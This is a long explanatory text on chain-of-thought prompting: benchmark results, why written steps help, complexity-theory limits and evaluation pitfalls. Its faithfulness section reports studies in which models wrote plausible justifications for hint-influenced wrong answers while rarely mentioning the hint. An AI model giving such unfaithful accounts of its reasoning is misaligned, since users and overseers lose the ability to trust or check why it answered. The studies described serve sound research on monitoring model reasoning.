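Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of math problems and uses the required answer format 80% of the time, whether or not it has solved the problem. A scorer that rejects every badly formatted answer will give it 72%, which understates its mathematical ability by 18 points. A scorer that checks only the format will give it 80%, and would do so even if the model solved none of the problems. Scoring the format and the answer separately avoids both mistakes.

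Evaluations also need to count missing answers separately. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on and always took the most probable token, the model got stuck repeating itself and ran out of tokens on 907 of 1,245 tasks (73%). With the recommended sampling settings, this happened on only 2.1% of tasks. Pass rates from the first run alone would have made reasoning seem very harmful to instruction following.

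When a constrained response is poor, the tester can repeat the request without the constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 9.33 shows that it could give a good explanation, which no one could have inferred from its five numbers. Similarly, after Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3 on checkable constraints, it became worse at answering open-ended requests but could still do mathematics about as well as before. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell only from 84.3% to 83.2%.

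## Asking for reasoning before the answer: the method and the tasks it helps

Reasoning before answering can help a model obey constraints, but researchers first developed the technique for arithmetic, where the gains are much larger. The arithmetic demonstrations in GPT-3's prompts went straight from question to answer. A model that copies this pattern has to produce 47 for the library problem without first writing down that the cart held 70 books, a step that chain-of-thought prompting gets it to include. Most of the evidence on which tasks benefit comes from models from 2022 to 2024, and later work has retested some of it.

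### Training models to show their work

The idea of reasoning before answering is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, which became the AQuA benchmark. Each problem came with a rationale, a short explanation in words and equations that leads to the answer. They trained a neural network to write the rationale and then choose one of five options, and it was correct 36.4% of the time. Other networks trained on the same problems got about 20%, the same as guessing.

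The other networks also wrote rationales, so rationales alone don't explain the difference. Ling and colleagues' network could, in addition, call operations such as multiplication and store the results. But it needed the rationales to learn which operations to use, because there were too many possible sequences to search without them.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, applied the idea to large language models. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the problem is. They let the model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer, which gives it more computation and lets it look back at what it has already worked out. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad follows the method taught in school:

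1. Add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1.
2. Add 2, 5 and the carried 1, and write 8.
3. Give the answer, 86.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. The larger models learned to add when trained to write the intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before the answer, while models trained on answers alone failed at every size. The models without a scratchpad also failed completely on numbers with nine or ten digits. Training a model first with a scratchpad and then on direct answers gave no significant benefit, which suggests that the model also has to write the steps during the test.

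Nye and colleagues also tried scratchpads without fine-tuning. With four demonstrations, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly using a scratchpad, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly. On predicting the output of short artificial Python programs, it scored 26.5% with a scratchpad and 11% without. The 26.5% depends on lenient scoring, because the model gave the final value under the wrong variable name, and a strict check would have scored it near zero.

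A scratchpad can also reduce accuracy if the model has had too little training with it. After fine-tuning on 374 human-written programming tasks, the model predicted the outputs correctly for 5.1% of test tasks with a scratchpad and 10.3% without one. Adding 17,000 programs that the model had generated to the fine-tuning data raised the score with a scratchpad to 17.3% and lowered the score without one to 5.1%.

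### Eight worked demonstrations

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did not train the model, but gave it demonstrations with the reasoning steps written in ordinary language. (Jason Wei also led the work on FLAN.) They wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used them for four sets of word problems. For AQuA, they took four demonstrations from its training set.

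In the usual few-shot prompt, the demonstration about the baker's rolls ends in just "A: 29", and a model that imitates it may well answer the library problem with 93. Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the demonstration's answer. Shortened to one demonstration, the prompt becomes:

> Q: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls on each. She sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? A: 4 trays with 12 rolls on each make 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. The baker sells 19, so 48 − 19 = 29 are left. The answer is 29.
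>
> Q: A library cart has 5 shelves with 14 books on each. Ines takes 23 books off the cart for repair. How many books are left on the cart? A:

A likely continuation is now:

> 5 shelves with 14 books on each hold 5 × 14 = 70 books. Ines takes off 23, so 70 − 23 = 47 are left. The answer is 47.

The table shows accuracy with direct answers and with a chain of thought for three of the largest models Wei and colleagues tested. Their "GPT-3" was text-davinci-002, which had been trained to follow instructions. They assumed it had 175 billion parameters.

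| Task | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems, two to eight steps) | 6.5 → 14.3 | 15.6 → 46.9 | 17.9 → 56.9 |
| MultiArith (simple word problems, several steps) | 7.6 → 44.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 42.2 → 94.7 |
| SingleOp (simple word problems, one step) | 73.2 → 76.2 | 90.9 → 88.8 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 25.5 → 20.6 | 24.8 → 35.8 | 25.2 → 35.8 |
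| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6 → 57.9 | 79.5 → 73.5 | 78.1 → 79.9 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | 62.4 → 65.4 | 65.9 → 65.4 | 68.6 → 77.8 |
| Sports (is a sentence about sports plausible?) | 59.5 → 85.8 | 69.6 → 82.4 | 80.5 → 95.4 |

With eight demonstrations in its prompt, PaLM scored 56.9% on GSM8K. The previous best result was 55%, from a GPT-3 fine-tuned on thousands of problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. The difference is within the margin of error, but matching that system with so few examples was remarkable.

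Chain-of-thought prompting helps much more on problems that take several steps. The one-step problems in SingleOp and the multi-step problems in MultiArith come from the same collection, but GPT-3's score fell 2.1 points on SingleOp and rose 57.9 on MultiArith. GPT-3 and PaLM had little room to improve on SingleOp, since both already scored above 90%. LaMDA had plenty of room but gained only 3 points there, compared with 37.3 on MultiArith.

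LaMDA's loss of 4.9 points on AQuA is probably not worth explaining. The test set has only about 250 questions, so a difference of that size could easily be chance, and both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-3's loss of 6 points on CommonsenseQA is less likely to be chance, because that test has more questions and GPT-3 scored far above the guessing rate.

Wei and colleagues also used artificial tasks to test whether a model can apply a procedure to inputs longer than those in its demonstrations. One task is to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The demonstrations used two-word names. With a chain of thought, PaLM got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right, but it got almost none right when it answered directly.

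A right answer can come from bad reasoning. When the researchers read 50 of LaMDA's chains that led to correct GSM8K answers, they found that only one or two (the main text and the appendix differ) had reached the answer by luck. Luck is much more likely on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so the written reasoning is weaker evidence there. Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, 46% were nearly correct, with a calculation slip or one missing step, and the rest had major errors of understanding or coherence.

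The demonstrations don't have to be in a particular style. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored between 11.1% and 17.6% with chains of thought written by different people or taken from the benchmark's training set, compared with 6.5% for direct answers. But some tasks depend heavily on the wording. Two of the researchers tried and failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third prompt, they could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

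Control experiments also tested possible explanations for why the method works by having the model write only dots or an equation instead of reasoning in words.

### An instruction instead of demonstrations

Worked demonstrations could have been teaching the model how to solve the problems. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed them and added only the words "Let's think step by step." Their method calls the model twice:

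1. The first prompt gives the question, followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
2. The second prompt contains everything so far, including the model's own reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program takes the first number it finds.

The second call is necessary because, without demonstrations, the model has no example of how to end its answer. For the library problem, the reasoning might end with "so there are 47 books on the cart and 23 in repair", and a program that took the last number would read 23. For multiple-choice questions, the second prompt is worded to get a letter instead.

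Kojima and colleagues tested this mainly on text-davinci-002:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| No demonstrations, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight demonstrations, direct answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On GSM8K, adding one general sentence to the prompt raised accuracy far more than adding eight solved problems without reasoning, and it achieved most of the gain from eight problems with reasoning. The sentence contains no arithmetic and no method for word problems, so it is clearly a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. The model already had most of the ability but didn't show it when asked for a direct answer. PaLM 540B improved by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

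The instruction also helped on joining last letters (0.2% to 57.6%) and on tracking objects as people swap them (31.3% to 52.4%). It didn't help on single-step arithmetic or commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. StrategyQA seemed to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers ended the prompt with a plain "The answer is", direct answering scored 54.3% and reasoning scored 2 points lower. The choice of direct-answer prompt can therefore make reasoning appear to help.

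### Taking a vote among several chains

A single chain of thought can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed sampling many chains for the same question and keeping the most common answer, a method they call self-consistency (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2022).

Let x be the prompt, r a chain of reasoning and a the final answer. Many different chains can lead to the same answer, so the answer's total probability is a sum over chains:

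p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x)

The most probable chain need not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose that for the library problem the most probable chain has probability 0.20 and ends in 93, while three other chains have probability 0.15 each and end in 47. One of those three might multiply first, and another might add up the shelves one at a time. Picking the most probable chain gives 93, though 47 has a total probability of 0.45.

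Nobody can add up every possible chain, so the method estimates the sum by sampling m of them and counting:

answer = the a that maximizes Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer from the i-th chain, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Suppose five samples end in 47, 93, 47, 57 and 47. The chain ending in 93 added instead of subtracting, and the one ending in 57 missed a borrow. Because these mistakes led to different answers, each wrong answer gets only one vote, and 47 wins with three.

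Wang and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' demonstrations and sampled 40 chains per question. Voting on the answers raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that a score of 80%, just above code-davinci-002's, would take a vastly larger model. PaLM also gained 12.5 points on AQuA and 6.3 on StrategyQA, but only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM reached 70.1% on GSM8K with voting and no demonstrations, so voting also made up for much of what the demonstrations had added.

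Voting can choose the correct answer even when fewer than half of the samples reach it. If the correct answer is 47 and it comes up 40% of the time, while no wrong answer comes up more than 10%, a vote over 40 samples will almost always choose 47. If 47 comes up 30% of the time and 93 comes up 50%, the vote will usually choose 93, and more samples will make that error more likely. As the number of samples grows, the voted score approaches the percentage of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

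Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole chain, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than counting votes equally, because the model gave similar probabilities to good and bad solutions.

The method requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't apply directly to essays. It also takes 40 times as much computation as generating a single chain, which is itself much longer than a direct answer.

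### Which tasks gain

These successes led many researchers to use chain of thought for anything that looked like reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined whether such wide use was justified. They searched the papers from three 2024 machine learning and language conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons.

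| Type of task | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

The last figure is the difference between an average of 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this difference as a success, because reasoning takes more computation. A fair comparison would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

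Published comparisons may also overstate the gains, since researchers are more likely to try chain of thought where they expect it to work. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, using prompts without demonstrations, and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. Adding demonstrations hardly changed which tasks benefited.

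Asking for reasoning first sometimes helped outside mathematics and formal reasoning. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 13 such datasets and found a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 comparisons. They used a very strict threshold (p below 0.00027) to allow for the number of tests, so some smaller gains may also be real. Nearly half of the 59 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, both of which include mathematics. Of the other gains that formed a pattern, most were on StrategyQA and MuSR, a set of long puzzles such as murder mysteries. Both are designed to require several steps.

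The researchers then split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. This is good evidence that the benefit on MMLU comes mostly from calculation. The equals sign is less useful for deciding when to ask for reasoning, because it may appear only in the response, after the model has started to calculate.

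Wei and colleagues had suggested that the method helps most on hard tasks with many steps. Sprague and colleagues' results narrow this to tasks whose steps also involve working something out. A StrategyQA question may require two facts, but combining them is easy once the model has recalled both. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic for the library problem. No such system exists for the question of where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup.

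To find out which part of the work benefits, they separated planning from execution. For GSM8K, the model first wrote a short Python program. For the library problem, it might be:

> books = 5 * 14
>
> left = books - 23

The model then either gave the result immediately or worked through the program in writing. In another version, a Python interpreter ran the program. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements, and an automated theorem prover replaced the interpreter.

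To get most of the gain, the models usually had to write out the execution as well as the plan, especially on problems with a lot of calculation. But an interpreter or theorem prover beat written reasoning in most cases, and Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such tools. Where a tool exists, it is often the better choice for practical use. Someone testing a model has to decide first whether to measure the ability of the model alone or of the model with a tool.

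A calculator doesn't fix errors in how a model sets up a problem, however. When Wei and colleagues had a program recompute the equations in PaLM's chains of thought, its GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Most of PaLM's remaining mistakes were therefore setup errors. LaMDA, a weaker model, gained 11.4 points from the same program on a collection of easier word problems.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

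People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six such tasks from psychology for language models, including some that could also process images. Chain-of-thought prompting made the models clearly worse at three of the tasks.

In the first, the model gets 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4% and Claude 3 Opus's from 70.7% to 62.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's didn't change significantly (65.9% to 67.7%). The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with direct answers from GPT-4o. Because these are different models, reasoning may not account for the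 whole drop.

The second task is to recognize a face among five that all match the same description of features such as hair color and age group. All six models tested scored lower with reasoning, although one model's drop was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Reasoning in words is poorly suited to this task because any description the model writes fits all five faces.

In the third, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle has a unique license plate. When answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every vehicle right. With reasoning, it needed 12.5, and it often still hadn't succeeded when the test stopped at 15. Its accuracy stuck at about eight out of ten, which is what a model would get by relying on the feature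 that works for eight of them. When told explicitly to match license plates, the model did as well with reasoning as without it, so reasoning had led it to a worse strategy but hadn't removed its ability to use the better one.

The other three tasks didn't follow the human pattern:

- Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions between sentences from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%.
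- It made no significant difference to judging how water would sit in tilted cups.
- It mostly helped in choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features. People may do badly at this because they can't remember all the features, whereas a model has them in its prompt.

Liu and colleagues looked for cases where chain-of-thought prompting hurts performance, so their results give little evidence of how common such cases are. But they show that a chain-of-thought score can understate an ability by more than 20 points. A tester who wants the best score a model can reach should test it both with and without chain-of-thought prompting, at least on tasks that depend on vague patterns, images or memorized exceptions.

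### What later tests have confirmed

Newer models show the same contrast between mathematics and general knowledge. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models and found average gains of 60.6 points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, against 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One of the three, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, scored 23.1% on GSM8K when answering directly and 91.1% with reasoning. Its direct score is only a little above PaLM's 17.9% in 2022, but its score with reasoning is far higher than PaLM's. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but progress on such problems seems to have come largely from models getting better at reasoning in writing.

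The results for programming were less uniform. On HumanEval, where the model writes short Python functions, reasoning lowered the Qwen model's score by 28.7 points and raised the other two models' scores by 9.1 and 23.2. The average gain of 1.2 points obscures these differences. The paper attributes them to model size, but three models are too few to establish that.

Liu and colleagues' figures for strings, faces and vehicles come from 2024 models, but there are related findings for newer ones. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, found that extended reasoning helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some trick questions and everyday physics questions that the model had first answered correctly. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models failed more often when they reasoned for longer about what other people believe or want. Limiting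 the number of reasoning tokens improved the results, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the failures, although harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning.

Newer models also make the original comparison harder to run. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that many of them write out their steps without being asked, and that a prompt that imposes its own steps may interfere. A test that only leaves out "think step by step" may then compare one chain of thought with another. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) is about this problem, which makes the choice of direct-answer prompt more important than it was in 2022.

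## Why writing out steps changes the answer

When a model writes "5 × 14 = 70" while working on the library problem, the 70 becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. This can help because the model can carry out more steps in sequence than its layers alone allow, and because it can replace a question that was rare in its training text with several that were common. Even when the written steps help, they may not fully describe how the model got its answer.

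### How a written token carries a result forward

GPT-3, PaLM and nearly all other large language models are transformers, in which each layer uses the output of the layer below. A step that depends on another step's result has to happen in a later layer, so the fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can do before it outputs a token. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add layers.

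Writing a token gets around this limit. The token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the first layer of that pass can use a result that the previous pass may have needed all its layers to compute.

Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf. Each move picks three neighboring places and moves the rightmost book in them to the left of the other two.

| Move | Places | Order afterwards |
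|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | C A B D E |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | C A E B D |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | E C A B D |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | E B C A D |

A model that writes down the order after every move only has to apply one move at a time, however many there are. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the moves within its layers. It can save layers by working in pairs, combining moves 1 and 2 at the same time as moves 3 and 4, and then combining the two results. Eight moves take three rounds this way, and 1,024 moves take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, but the number of layers is fixed.

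Some long lists of updates are much easier. To find which side of a coin is up after someone has turned it over many times, a model only needs to know whether the number of turns is odd, and it can count them all at once. Counting doesn't work for the books because the order of the moves matters. Doing move 2 before move 1 gives E A B C D instead of C A E B D.

### The theorems and what they assume

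Perhaps some cleverer method could solve the book puzzle in a fixed number of layers. To study such questions, theorists treat a single pass as a circuit, a network of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of that length. The gates in these circuits compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. In the class NC¹, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes at most two inputs.

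The book puzzle is in NC¹ because it can be solved by working in pairs. It is also among the hardest problems in that class, so a fixed-depth solution would mean that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Theorists generally expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing t tokens before it answers a question of length n:

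TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing t tokens. Ignoring logarithmic factors, writing t tokens does not let a transformer solve problems that would take a Turing machine vastly more than t steps.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can do | Unproved assumption behind the limit or gain |
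|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | None |
| About log n | Little more, and still not finding a route along one-way links | L ≠ NL |
| About n | Track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the books | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About n² | Find a route along one-way links | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | TC⁰ ≠ P |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. L and NL are classes of problems that need very little memory, and NL also allows the machine to guess. The last three assumptions are needed only to show that a transformer couldn't do the same without writing anything.

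According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues (2023) had already shown that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that T written steps are enough for transformers to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

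The assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹ was still open in September 2026 (He, Fan and colleagues, *Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). Theorists may be a long way from settling it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that nobody has found an explicit problem that is provably too hard for TC⁰ circuits once their depth exceeds a small constant. In November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about computing with additions and multiplications. But Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that the result doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

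One version of the claim needs no unproven assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of a transformer's numbers grow slowly with the length of the input, just enough for it to count over the whole text. Li and colleagues show that if each number instead has a fixed number of bits, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is like TC⁰ without the majority votes. AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long list contains an odd number of ones. A transformer with fixed precision would therefore fail even the coin problem on long enough inputs if it had to answer directly, but it could solve the problem by writing down the coin's state after each turn.

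These theorems are about what a model could do with suitable weights, so they don't show that training will find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealized form of attention. The limits apply only as inputs grow. The library problem has two steps, and multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out a model answering 47 in a single pass.

### Testing the limit on real models

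He and colleagues trained small transformers on a harder version of the book puzzle, in which each move can be any of 60 rearrangements. Models trained to write the result after every move solved puzzles of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers let a model finish its chain and then replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would achieve (one in 60, or 1.7%).

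Models without a chain of thought tracked more moves when they had more layers. They followed about the first 8 moves correctly with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight, even though training had given them the right intermediate result at every position. This roughly fits the theory, since each extra layer allows more combining but no fixed number of layers is enough for every length.

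Other results in the paper fit the theory less well. A model that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing, although a four-layer model can follow about 30 moves in one pass. The models without a chain also failed on a related puzzle that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. In both cases training apparently failed to find a solution that exists, so a low score without written steps doesn't prove that the task requires them.

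The same caution applies to larger models. When the puzzle was put into words, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-move problems and 29% of eight-move problems with its full chain. None of the Qwen3 models scored above 3% at any length when the chain was replaced with filler or left out. He et al. take this as support for their theorems. However, the models did just as badly without a chain on a puzzle that needs only counting, so the need for sequential computation can't fully explain the results.

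### Connecting facts that rarely appear together

Short problems need a different explanation. *Why Think Step by Step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that a chain of thought helps because training text is local, meaning that closely related things appear together and distantly related ones appear separately.

Suppose that a small press prints 90% of its books on cotton paper, and that 80% of books on cotton paper last a century, compared with 10% of other books. Articles about the press mention its paper, and articles about paper mention how long it lasts, but no article says how long the press's books last. A model asked directly has no examples to go on and may fall back on the rate for all books, say 20%. If the model first considers the paper, it can combine two things it knows:

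p(lasts | press) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

This sum assumes that the press affects how long a book lasts only through the paper. A model that writes out its reasoning writes "cotton paper" 90% of the time and continues from there instead of computing the sum, so the sum describes the average over many chains. Voting in self-consistency relies on the same kind of average.

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models on artificial data in which only closely related variables appeared together. The models made more accurate estimates for distant pairs when they first worked through the variables in between. This advantage disappeared when the training data didn't group closely related variables together.

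Tong and colleagues give the argument a more general form. They split a task into K steps and prove an upper limit on the model's error:

error on the task ≤ Σₖ wₖ · (largest error on step k in training)

The weight wₖ grows quickly if the demonstrations leave it unclear what step k is. Chain of thought should therefore help when the model learned each step well in training and the prompt makes the steps easy to identify. This result is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that splitting a task will reduce the actual error.

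This account fits the library problem well. "5 × 14 = 70" and "70 − 23 = 47" must each appear many times in a huge body of text, while 5 × 14 − 23 is probably much rarer. The account also fits GPT-3's trouble with problems that combine two operations, even on single digits. Both accounts could apply to a long calculation, because it takes many dependent steps and the model has seen each step far more often than the whole calculation.

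### Dots, equations and reasoning after the answer

A chain of thought might help simply by giving the model more tokens to compute with, or by making relevant knowledge easier to retrieve. Wei and colleagues tested these possibilities in 2022 by changing the demonstrations they gave to LaMDA and PaLM.

In one version, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It did about as well as when it answered directly. The comparison isn't perfect, because an equation is much shorter than an explanation in words, so the dots gave the model less extra computation than a full chain of thought would have.

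In another version, the demonstrations gave the answer before the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers, although the prompt contained the same worked explanations. If the benefit of these explanations came from helping the model retrieve the right knowledge, accuracy should have risen. The model has to write its own reasoning before the answer to benefit from it.

Writing only an equation before the answer helped on problems with one or two steps, where the equation is easy to derive from the question, but it didn't help much on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues concluded that the questions in GSM8K are too hard to translate directly into an equation, and that the model needs ordinary language to work out what to calculate.

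Later work showed that dots can sometimes help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on artificial puzzles, such as finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With rows of dots, the models solved puzzles that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. But they learned to use the dots only when their training data showed how to split the problem into parts. LaMDA and PaLM had no such training, which may be why dots didn't help them.

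The type of puzzle also matters because, as He and colleagues put it, filler adds width and not depth. A model can check many groups of three numbers side by side, and the dots give it extra positions for doing so. It can't track the books this way, because every dot is the same and so carries no result back to the first layer.

### How much models can do without written steps

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows how much sequential computation the questions require, so researchers have to measure how well models answer when their chain of thought is removed. He et al. did this with four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model finish its reasoning, then replaced it with filler and made the model answer immediately.

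Without a written chain of thought, the models' accuracy on 500 problems from MATH fell by 52 to 60 points. They still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, with the largest model doing best. The loss was similar for small and large models because the larger ones solved more problems both with and without the chain. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition for high-school students, and 69 points on the 2025 one.

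These scores probably understate what the models could do without written steps. The models had been trained to reason at length, and suddenly having to answer after a page of filler is unlike anything they would normally be given. A fairer test would train or prompt a model to answer directly. For tasks such as sorting messages into categories, a developer may prefer a model that never writes out its reasoning. Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, gives a probability for every possible answer in a single pass.

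### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A chain of thought may not record how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like an explanation. Researchers call a chain faithful if it gives the actual reasons for the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by changing prompts in ways that should be irrelevant to the answer. In one experiment they reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the right answer was always (A), and in another the user suggested an answer. When these changes favored a wrong answer, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard fell by as much as 36 points. The models often wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern or suggestion that had influenced them.

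Reasoning models mention such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models could answer the hinted questions without much reasoning, so these figures may not apply to problems that require many steps.

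Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked instead whether the answer depends on the chain. They cut chains short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's final answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks. On three of eight multiple-choice tests, having the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model would usually have given the same answer without it. On AQuA, the algebra benchmark, it did so more than 60% of the time.

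He and colleagues' results on the AIME are closer to the AQuA result. When they kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's chain, the model could answer correctly about as often as that part already contained the answer:

| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers | Chains that already contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

On problems this hard, the model evidently reaches the answer while writing the chain. If the answer had been fixed from the start and the chain had served only to justify it, the model should have done much better with only the first quarter of the chain.

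Once the chain is finished, getting the answer from it takes little work. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though the answer was still intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. The order of the steps may still matter while the model is writing them, since the researchers shuffled the sentences only after the model had written them in order.

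A chain can be necessary for the right answer and still leave out much of what led to it. The model produces each new token with a full pass through its layers, and that pass can use a hint or rule out an alternative without any of this appearing in the text. To raise accuracy, the chain only has to store results that later passes can use, and the theorems by He and colleagues hold even if no person can read the chain. If Qwen3-32B solves an AIME problem, that is good evidence of mathematical ability whether or not the chain is faithful. Finding out why a model chose an answer takes a further test, such as removing the suspected hint and asking again.

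## Models trained to reason, and what prompting still adds

Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model, so users don't have to ask it to think step by step. Companies began releasing such models in 2024. Their training greatly raises scores on hard problems, and researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it already had.

OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known reasoning model. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits o1's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. On the AIME, o1 scored high enough to place among the top 500 students in the United States. OpenAI didn't publish the method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that achieved similar results.

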